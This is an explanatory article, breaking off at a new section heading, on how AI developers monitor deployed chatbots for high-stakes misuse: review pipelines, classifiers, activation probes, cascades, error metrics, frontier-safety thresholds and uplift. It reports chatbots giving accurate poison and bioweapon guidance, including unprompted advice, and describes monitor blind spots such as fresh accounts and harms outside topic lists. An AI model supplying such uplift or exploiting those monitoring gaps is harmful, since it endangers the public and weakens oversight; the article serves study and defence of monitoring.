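# How developers define, label and detect high-stakes misuse of deployed language models

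## How a deployed language model is monitored

Companies that offer language models to the public run software that checks live exchanges between the model and its users for harmful content or intent. Any such system is called a monitor, whether it is a list of banned words or a second language model. Many of the exchanges a monitor flags break a rule without endangering anyone, but a few could lead to significant harm, for instance when a user wants help with a weapon or is planning an attack. These are called high-stakes interactions, and developers disagree about which exchanges qualify.

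A parent running late might ask a chatbot, "What time is the school's east entrance locked?" A caterer, a pupil who left a bag behind, or someone who means to walk in with a gun might ask the same question in the same words. A monitor that blocked the answer would achieve little, since the chatbot probably lacks the school's timetable and anyone can try the door. But a monitor that ignored the message could miss a planned attack if this was the only practical question in a conversation otherwise about past shootings.

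### One message through the pipeline

OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how ChatGPT's monitoring can handle such a message. Automated tools first analyse what users write and how they behave. These tools include classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before they answer), blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. The school question alone would probably pass all of these checks, because it mentions neither a weapon nor a victim. But OpenAI acknowledges that a message that looks harmless by itself can be worrying as part of a pattern.

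Suppose a user has spent the week asking how earlier school attackers got into the building, and a classifier gives the conversation a high score. The system raises a flag, which marks an exchange as needing a further check or an action. A trained reviewer then reads the message, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". If the user turns out to be writing a dissertation on school security, the reviewer can dismiss the case or give it a low priority. Otherwise, the reviewer can find a breach of policy or pass the case on for a more detailed review.

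When OpenAI decides that a user's offence merits a ban, it disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists milder measures, namely warnings and limits on access, and includes the severity of the violation and the user's past violations among the factors the company weighs. According to the same page, a case can also enter the pipeline through a report from a user or an outsider.

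Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, assessing the level of risk against structured criteria. The last step is a referral, in which the developer itself reports a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI does this when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The April post describes these stages but contains no figures for any of them, including how many conversations the tools flag and how many of those the reviewers dismiss.

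### When a check runs, and how much it covers

By the time a human reviewer opens a case, the user has usually received an answer. Other checks run while the model is writing and can stop the answer before it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system, built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

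Who is affected by a wrong flag depends on when the check runs. If a blocking check wrongly flags a chemistry student's question, the student doesn't get an answer, so developers keep such errors very rare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a successor to the earlier system, compares classifiers set to refuse only 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. If a later check wrongly flags a chat, a reviewer loses some time and the user loses some privacy, though the user may never find out. Developers can therefore let later checks flag more chats, but these checks can't take back instructions the model has already given.

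Checks also differ in how much they cover. OpenAI's help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a tool that scans individual prompts, model completions and uploaded files. OpenAI checks the whole account as well. Its report to the European Union on its moderation in 2024 describes an automated system that records each account's policy violations, warns the user, and can cut off access after repeated misuse.

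Account-level checks matter most when individual requests look innocent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* (2025) quotes OpenAI's examples of ambiguous activity, which include translating a text, modifying code and creating a website. Fraud rings and small businesses both need to do these things. OpenAI therefore looked for patterns in the behaviour of known kinds of offender instead of at isolated exchanges. This approach is weaker against someone using a new account, because a pattern takes time to form and the account has no history.

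In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. OpenAI may also pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). Under the same announcement, teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when they show no sign of violent intent (CNA, *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*).

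### The main kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a word list, which flags any text containing a listed term. It takes almost no computing power to run, but it would flag a crime novelist's use of the word "bomb" and miss the school question, which contains no suspicious word.

A trained text classifier is a model that developers fit to labelled examples. A label is a judgement about an example, such as high stakes, low stakes or a score, that developers use to train or test a monitor. The classifier scores each new text for every category it has learned. It can detect phrasing and context that a word list misses, but to add a category, developers generally have to collect new examples and retrain it.

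Developers can also prompt a general language model to judge an exchange by giving it the text and a written instruction, then turning its verdict into a score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often refused to respond to the harmful material they were supposed to assess. The researchers therefore gave the model two ready-made continuations, one calling the exchange high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compared how likely the model rated each. When a policy changes, developers only need to edit the prompted monitor's instruction. However, this kind of monitor takes a lot of compute, because a whole language model has to process every exchange it checks.

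An activation probe avoids most of that expense. It is a small classifier that reads the internal numbers, or activations, that a model computes while processing text. The monitored model has to compute these anyway in order to answer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a given layer of the model produces a long list of numbers. One simple kind of probe averages these lists over all the tokens into a single list $\bar{a}$ and computes

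$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{a} + b)$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Training the probe finds good values for $w$ and $b$ without changing the large model. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes performed roughly as well as medium-sized language-model monitors while using about a millionth of the computation.

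Monitors that use less compute make more mistakes, so developers combine them with more accurate ones in a cascade. The first monitor screens everything and passes some cases to people or to a monitor that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a simple first layer rejected most of the negatives and left the heavy computation for ambiguous cases. McKenzie and colleagues send on the exchanges whose probe scores lie closest to the middle of the ranking, where the probe is least certain, and then average the two monitors' scores.

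A cascade can improve detection as well as reduce computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that, on exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a probe combined with a small separate classifier could resist attacks better than the classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. The paper also reports that a probe and a separate classifier tend to make more different errors than two separate classifiers do, so each can catch some of what the other misses. OpenAI's pipeline is also a cascade, and its reviewers and investigators are the last and most expensive stages.

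### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a monitor scores a million exchanges, of which 200 (0.02%) are high-stakes. The counts in this example are invented, but cases this rare occur in practice. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sampled user prompts at OpenAI and found self-harm in 0.04% of them and hateful content with threats in 0.017%.

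| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly high-stakes | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,800 | 999,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 998,840 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are high-stakes, here 0.02%. Recall is the share of high-stakes exchanges that the monitor flags (160 of 200, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags (1,000 of 999,800, or about 0.1%). Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are truly high-stakes (160 of 1,160, or about 14%). Although this monitor flags only about one harmless exchange in a thousand, about six of every seven cases that reach a reviewer are false alarms.

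Accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. The monitor in the table classifies about 99.9% of exchanges correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would classify about 99.98% correctly. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their annotators' labels. Annotators and auditors could agree almost perfectly just because nearly every sample was harmless, so for each category the team audited ten samples that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%.

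Precision is also easy to misread because it depends on the share of exchanges in the test set that are high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half of the exchanges were high-stakes. On such a set, the monitor in the table would have a precision of 99.9%, with its recall and false positive rate unchanged.

All these figures except the base rate change with the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a flag. Researchers summarize performance across all thresholds with AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random high-stakes exchange above a random low-stakes one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but a monitor with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at the strict thresholds that a blocking check needs. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues chose as their best had an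 AUROC above 0.95 on the development data, but the highest recall they reported for a probe at a 1% false positive rate was 43%.

OpenAI has not published enough figures to fill in such a table for ChatGPT. The company made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but as Rijo noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), it did not say how many users or conversations were behind them, or how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to particular metrics.

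### From content moderation to rare, severe harm

The first monitors for language models came out of general content moderation, the work of keeping abuse and obscenity off online platforms. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that misuse of the company's models often took different forms from those it had feared most.

The classifier that Markov and colleagues published that August covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It scored three severe subcategories separately: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. To find enough rare examples, the team sampled live traffic at random and then added messages that received high or uncertain scores from the current model, which turned up to 22 times more undesired content. The classifier scored what a text depicts or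 supports. "I will kill you" counted as violence, although the researchers acknowledged that it might be acceptable in fiction. A question about a locked door depicts and supports nothing in these categories, so a classifier of this kind has no basis for flagging it.

By December 2023 Meta had a monitor designed for chatbot conversations. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that existing moderation tools enforced fixed policies and did not separate the risk posed by the user from the risk posed by the model. Their monitor was a language model whose input included the policy and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is a safe question, and the chatbot recommends stealing one from a zoo, which is an unsafe reply.

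Llama Guard was still a general tool. It grouped guns, explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons in one category, which accounted for only 166 of the 13,997 prompts in the dataset, compared with 3,915 for criminal planning. Anthropic's classifiers of 2025 and 2026 targeted only rare and very severe harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. In mid-2025, McKenzie and colleagues instead trained probes to detect high-stakes exchanges of any sort, including requests for medical or investment advice.

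That leaves four views of what makes an exchange high-stakes, and the importance of the school question depends on which one is used. If the criterion is the scale of possible harm, the question may rank low, because an attack on one school would do less harm than a biological weapon could. If the criterion is uplift, which is how much a model's help raises a person's ability to do harm compared with what they could do without it, the question also ranks low, because a locking time adds almost no uplift. If the criterion is the user's intent to act soon, the same question could be the most important line in the conversation. The broadest view includes any exchange with serious consequences, which puts a patient's question about a drug dose in the same class as the gunman's question.

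## High stakes as the scale of the possible harm

A developer can closely examine only a small fraction of its traffic. One way to choose that fraction is to rank exchanges by severity, meaning how bad the harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Under this approach, the developer should reserve its strictest classifiers and most experienced investigators for the few subjects where one successful user could kill a great many people or cause vast damage. Other harms, including most violent crime, get the ordinary checks.

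### Why severity might come first

The argument is based on expected harm. If $p$ is the chance that a missed exchange leads to an attack and $H$ is the number of people the attack would kill, then missing the exchange leads to $p \times H$ deaths on average. Suppose a missed threat against a school has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in an attack that kills five people, or 0.05 expected deaths. Suppose also that a missed request for help with a pathogen has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in an outbreak, but the outbreak would kill 50,000 people, or 0.5 expected deaths. The pathogen request is therefore the higher priority for review, even though it is a thousand times less likely to lead to any deaths.

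The calculation is weakest in its estimate of $p$. In this example, the pathogen request would rank below the school threat if its chance of causing an outbreak were below 1 in a million, and nobody has the data to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million. The calculation gives a good reason to watch for catastrophic misuse, but it doesn't determine how many reviewers a developer should move from other harms to do so.

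Some of the largest harms are also irreversible, which strengthens the case for focusing on them. A bank can refund a fraud victim, and a developer can study the fraud and retrain its monitor, but the developer can't undo a pandemic or get another chance to prevent it. A narrow focus also has little effect on ordinary users. Few people ask how to grow a dangerous pathogen, so strictly blocking that subject mainly inconveniences biologists.

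The California Legislature similarly wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

### Where companies and lawmakers draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's plan for handling dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), used the same economic threshold but referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands. OpenAI explains in a footnote to the current version that it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

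OpenAI lists a capability only if it meets several conditions besides the size of the possible harm. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021. It must also either happen at once or be impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research) currently meet all these conditions. Nuclear and radiological weapons do not, and OpenAI keeps them in a second group for further study.

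The list may soon change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late October the company was still classifying new models under the April 2025 version, as Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) shows.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets a second, much lower bar. Its definition of "systemic risk" includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. An attack that killed 60 people would therefore count as a systemic risk but fall far short of severe harm as the Preparedness Framework defines it. According to the OpenAI (2026) announcement, the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own decisions,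 while the newer document shows how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

The lower figures match those in SB 53. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarizes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion, in one incident. OpenAI's wording mentions deaths but not injuries, although it gives the figure as an example of severe harm, not the full definition.

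The second part of the California definition, which matters more for monitoring, requires the model's contribution to take a certain form. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists helping to create or release chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the developer's control. The law leaves out risks from publicly accessible information and harms to which the model made no material contribution.

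Anthropic has deliberately avoided defining "catastrophic risk" with a number. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. The company deals with SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance documents. Anthropic comes closest to setting a threshold of its own in a footnote on novel chemical and biological weapons, which limits the concern to weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.

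Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two grades of harm, "severe" and a lower grade, "significant", which was added in the April 2026 version. Its definitions of capability levels include no casualty or financial figures. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member at GovAI, a research organization, welcomed the new grade but objected that Google never explains how the two grades differ in practice. The two capability levels for CBRN weapons are almost identical apart from the grade of harm.

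| Text | Term | People harmed | Money lost | Areas covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
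| SB 53, in Mayer Brown's and Goodwin's summaries | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure | Includes chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
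| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Severe or significant harm | No figure in the capability levels | No figure in the capability levels | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |

If "thousands" means at least two thousand, OpenAI's own threshold is at least forty times California's in lives and at least two hundred times in money. Yet the lists of risk areas overlap heavily, probably because the texts share an origin. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI has since used California's figures, in turn, in a company document. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that several groups independently found the right areas.

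### From a casualty figure to a classifier

None of these definitions mentions conversations, so a developer has to translate its definition into criteria for conversations before a monitor can use it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows the first stages of this translation.

OpenAI starts with the harm figure and looks for ways a model could contribute to an event of that size. It draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments to identify the four areas in the table. For CBRN, the concern is that a model might make it much easier for malicious people to design, obtain or use a weapon, or increase the damage they could do.

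OpenAI then divides most of the areas into tiers of capability. In the lowest CBRN tier, a model offers little more than a search engine would, or gives minor help to experts. In the middle tier, it gives novices with a basic technical background enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. Examples of this help include successful troubleshooting and specialist-level advice that a layperson would struggle to find online. In the top tier, a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or complete the whole process of making a biological weapon without a human.

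OpenAI's published text doesn't give rules for classifying individual messages either, though it names the kinds of monitoring the company uses after launch.

The first is a list of topics. The team has to expand "known biological or chemical threats" into a list of specific pathogens and toxic agents and the stages of turning them into weapons. Anthropic's policy lists some of these stages for novel weapons: designing the agent, verifying that it works, formulating it and spreading it. The team also has to decide how to treat related subjects such as vaccine research, pesticides and the history of attacks.

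The second document is a written policy that sets out what the classifier, or the people who label its training examples, should allow within each topic. For nerve agents, it might allow a nursing student to ask how they stop a person breathing and a hospital to ask how to decontaminate patients, but forbid instructions for production. The hard cases fall in between, such as a request to explain a step in a published chemistry paper. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after such a document, a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden kinds of content that the company used to generate training examples.

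A developer has to decide where in the pipeline to apply its policy. Anthropic (2026) includes on its policy page an October 2024 plan for the safeguards it would need once a model crossed certain capability thresholds. Real-time classifiers would check the prompt and the unfinished answer, and a slower cascade of checks would examine the exchange afterwards. The plan also included special access for vetted partners and a rapid response to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

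The current policy ties classifiers to capability thresholds in the same way. When a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1), Anthropic commits to running classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. When a model could replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons (CB-2), the company extends equally strong protection to a wider set of uses. The list of guarded topics therefore grows as models improve, and a question that was answered last year may trigger a classifier this year even though the worst harm it could contribute to is no greater.

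### What the translation loses

Developers use a casualty figure to define high-stakes misuse, but not to label or detect it. A classifier can't be used to determine from a question about a poison whether the user wants to contaminate a reservoir or kill a spouse, and a topic list covers both. In practice, developers use the topic as a proxy for the scale of the harm. A monitor built this way can be stricter about a plan to poison one person than about a plan to shoot twenty, which is hard to defend if scale is supposed to be the criterion.

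Capability thresholds create a different problem, because they describe what a model could do for someone rather than what a particular user is doing with it. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026 and rates it Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of two levels. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI nonetheless released Terra to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections it had built for an earlier Critical model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's example of a job for Terra is copying details from invoices into accounting software. The Critical rating is the same whether a user has Terra process an invoice or attack a power grid, so it can't help a monitor tell the two exchanges apart.

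The tier tables sometimes come closer to describing messages, but their ranking is then hard to follow. The lowest cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes requests for publicly documented attack code and generic questions about methods. It also includes coordinated campaigns against several organizations and advice that helps such campaigns last longer. These may belong together as measures of a model's sophistication, but a reviewer comparing a student's generic question with a live campaign against several hospitals would see no reason to rank them equally.

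Developers can also be more cautious when classifying models than when classifying messages. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is workable because a company releases only a few models each year and the decision leads to extra safeguards. The same rule would flag nearly every message, because nobody can rule out that a question about fermentation is one step in a weapons project, or that the question about the school's east entrance comes from a gunman.

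Developers therefore have to judge which routes to disaster are plausible, which agents belong on the list, and which questions about those agents are harmless. Google DeepMind concedes that even its assessments of whole models "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The topic lists need not be arbitrary, since experts can give good reasons for worrying more about a contagious pathogen than about a household cleaner. But starting from a precise figure, such as 50 deaths, doesn't make a classifier's decisions precise.

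### Harms outside the list

A planned school shooting would meet almost none of the criteria in these frameworks. It would kill far fewer people than the thousands in OpenAI's definition, and probably fewer than 50. It would also fail OpenAI's "net new" condition, because people carried out such attacks long before language models existed.

An attack can kill many people and still fall outside the list. The truck bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people, more than three times California's figure. If a chatbot helped plan a similar bombing, the attack would fit none of the forms that Goodwin lists, because conventional explosives are not CBRN weapons and a human would be in charge throughout. Google DeepMind's new grade of "significant" harm wouldn't cover it either, because that grade lowers the threshold for CBRN weapons without adding other weapons.

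Whether a harm appears on a developer's list can depend on something other than its severity, as OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows. In April 2025 OpenAI removed manipulation from the risks that its Preparedness Framework covers. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring for violations. A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation among the four areas of its Frontier Governance Framework, where it explains that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than tests before release. This makes sense for influence operations, which are easier to recognize from many accounts acting together than from a test of what one model can write. But the Preparedness Framework covers only capabilities that OpenAI can measure, so it can exclude a harm for which live monitoring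 is the main defence. A list designed for release decisions may therefore be unsuitable for deciding which conversations to monitor.

Defenders of the scale view reply that other rules cover these harms, and the companies' documents support this. OpenAI notes beside its definition of severe harm that its safety work addresses many lesser harms. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind points to Google's wider set of safety practices. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to the company's rules for model behaviour, its usage limits and its investigations of misuse. Having a separate plan for large-scale harm therefore doesn't imply that a company is indifferent to smaller harms.

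The reply answers the charge that developers ignore smaller attacks, but it is less convincing about how carefully they have to guard against them. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model with a High capability in a listed area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework sets no such condition for a model that is good at helping someone plan a shooting. SB 53's reporting duties have a similar limit, because they cover catastrophic risk, which excludes an ordinary shooting. According to Mayer Brown, large developers must regularly summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

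The rules for smaller attacks also use a different criterion. OpenAI's test for a referral is an imminent and credible risk to others, with no minimum number of victims. A threat against one named person can therefore meet the test when a vague question about pandemics might not.

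## High stakes as the help an answer gives

The stakes of an exchange can be defined by uplift, which is how much the answer increases the user's ability to cause harm. A list of dangerous topics can't measure uplift, because it classifies the subject and not the model's answer. If a user asks how a notorious poisoner killed his victims and the chatbot repeats what any encyclopedia contains, the subject is frightening, but the exchange isn't high-stakes because the user is no better able to poison anyone. Another user might ask why a laboratory procedure keeps failing at the same step, without mentioning what the product is for. Thousands of students could ask the same question, but the exchange is high-stakes if a correct answer could remove the last obstacle between the user and a weapon.

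This argument amends the expected-harm calculation. Multiplying the chance of an attack by its death toll charges an exchange with the whole attack, even if the attacker would have succeeded without the model. If $p_1$ is the user's chance of success with the answer, $p_0$ is the chance without it, and $H$ is the death toll as before, then the answer adds

$$(p_1 - p_0) \times H$$

expected deaths. When a library book would have served the user equally well, $p_1$ equals $p_0$ and the answer adds nothing, however large $H$ is.

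Researchers who measure uplift usually narrow it further. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, 2026) counts only the added ability of a non-expert to plan or carry out a CBRN attack, compared with what public tools alone would allow. The team wanted a definition for deciding whether to release a model, but someone labelling conversations has to apply the same idea to one user and one answer.

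### What a labeller has to estimate

The labeller first needs to estimate the user's starting skill, because an explanation that greatly improves a beginner's chances of success may be useless to a specialist. For most kinds of weapon, Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no scientific training, reasoning that they couldn't act on a model's guidance. They also excluded experts, who could plan an attack without it. Most of their participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. A chat rarely shows the user's skill level, so the labeller often has to guess, and a different guess can change the label.

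The labeller must also decide what the user could have found elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group an ordinary search engine. According to their survey of company frameworks, Meta's baseline also includes existing AI models, while OpenAI's "net new" condition uses the tools available in about 2021. If every company counts its rivals' chatbots as freely available, each can truthfully claim that its own answer added nothing, even when the chatbots together have made an attack much easier. A fixed date avoids this problem but becomes harder to apply each year, because fewer labellers can say what a patient person would have found with a 2021 search engine.

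How much an answer helps also depends on its quality. A confident but wrong instruction can have negative uplift, because it wastes the attacker's time and materials. Only someone who knows the subject can spot the error, so the developer needs specialists to label the conversations it least wants to share.

The hardest part is working out which obstacle the answer removes. Suppose a project has three steps, which the user would complete with chances of 90%, 50% and 2%. The chance of completing all three is 0.9%. An answer that makes the 90% step certain raises that to only 1%, while an answer that raises the 2% step to 20% brings it to 9%. A few lines of troubleshooting can therefore deserve a higher label than a long introduction to the subject. But the labeller has to know which step was the bottleneck, and the user may mention only the step they are asking about.

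Uplift, meaning how much an answer helps the user, is a sensible criterion for deciding which answers to block but a poor one for deciding which users to worry about. If a user announces a plan to kill people and the model refuses to help, the exchange counts as low-stakes because the user's chances of success haven't changed.

### Anthropic's two levels of help

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels classify whole models by the uplift they give, and each level has its own reference user. CB-1 covers known weapons, and its reference user has a basic technical background. *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on Claude Mythos Preview's system card (the developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks), gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. To reach CB-1, a model must help this person both obtain and deploy a weapon that could do catastrophic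 damage.

CB-2, the level for novel weapons, concerns help to a team that lacks a rare kind of expert. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes a change in the level's wording that Anthropic calls a clarification. The level used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but since version 3.3 of the policy, a model reaches it only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

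Anthropic's 2026 system cards show how fine the distinction has become. In June the company treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. *Claude Fable 5* describes this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic treated Opus 5 the same way in July. In September it again judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". A model can evidently help a capable team substantially and stay below CB-2, as long as the team still needs its specialist. The older wording might have been harder to reconcile with the June warning.

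According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, most of Anthropic's finding depends on tests in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. If a company remains unsure after tests like these, a labeller with one transcript and a few minutes will often be unsure too. The levels are still useful because they make the labeller choose which kind of user to assess the help for. An answer about a known weapon may help a graduate enormously without helping a state laboratory at all, and the graduate may have no use for a suggestion that would save the laboratory a year.

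### The same kinds of answer, judged differently

Two newspaper investigations in 2026 showed how much competent people can disagree when they judge such answers. The Wall Street Journal's investigation, published on 25 July, involved conversations from ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Hundreds of users had asked about making poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, and employees kept finding problematic answers after its release. Employees said that even high school biology students could follow some of the guides. OpenAI still lowered the model's risk rating that autumn, and executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often because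 refusals would block health researchers.

Biology and terrorism experts who reviewed conversations for the Journal found some answers "lethally accurate", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, which US law did not require. The company said that its safety measures had become "significantly stronger", that it trains its models to refuse requests for harmful instructions, and that it tests every model before release. It also pointed to its usual standard for police referrals, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*.

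The employees and the outside experts judged whether the answers were correct and easy to follow, which is only part of uplift. An accurate, simple guide adds little if a short search would turn up the same guide or if the hard part is manual skill. The Journal's evidence does have an advantage over most tests because the users were not experts hired to find weaknesses, though some may still have been testing the system. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports that nobody could tell whether similar prompts sent to other companies' chatbots were malicious or stress tests.

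Three months earlier, the New York Times had obtained more than a dozen exchanges from scientists who probe chatbots. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer who sometimes poses as a crime writer or an ethicist and often as a version of himself. Another source, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company. He was alarmed that it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Such unprompted advice is directly relevant to uplift because beginners often don't know what to ask.

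Company staff read the exchanges differently. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what someone would need to act. OpenAI said that one of the examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the companies also argued that the outputs reflected public information. The companies have an interest in a low estimate of how much their models helped, but they may still be right. A scientist in the Midwest conceded that the long answer he had received was not fully accurate, but thought it could still help someone with harmful intent.

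Much of this disagreement comes from picturing different users. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, and compared the task to taking apart and reassembling a Swiss watch. But he thought AI could be far more dangerous in the hands of people with technical expertise. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, told the Times that experienced actors struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon. An answer that a novice couldn't use may still help an experienced actor, so a company that judges it only by the novice may be wrong to call it harmless.

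Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its five biological cases involved working scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Anthropic banned them but admitted that it couldn't "assert that they intended harm". Their requests were dual-use, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and the company noted that the same information might help to develop a vaccine. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, stressed that the user in one case was a military institution when he explained the case to The New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic could not have judged whether to worry from the amount of help alone, because a vaccine laboratory might have received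 just as much.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

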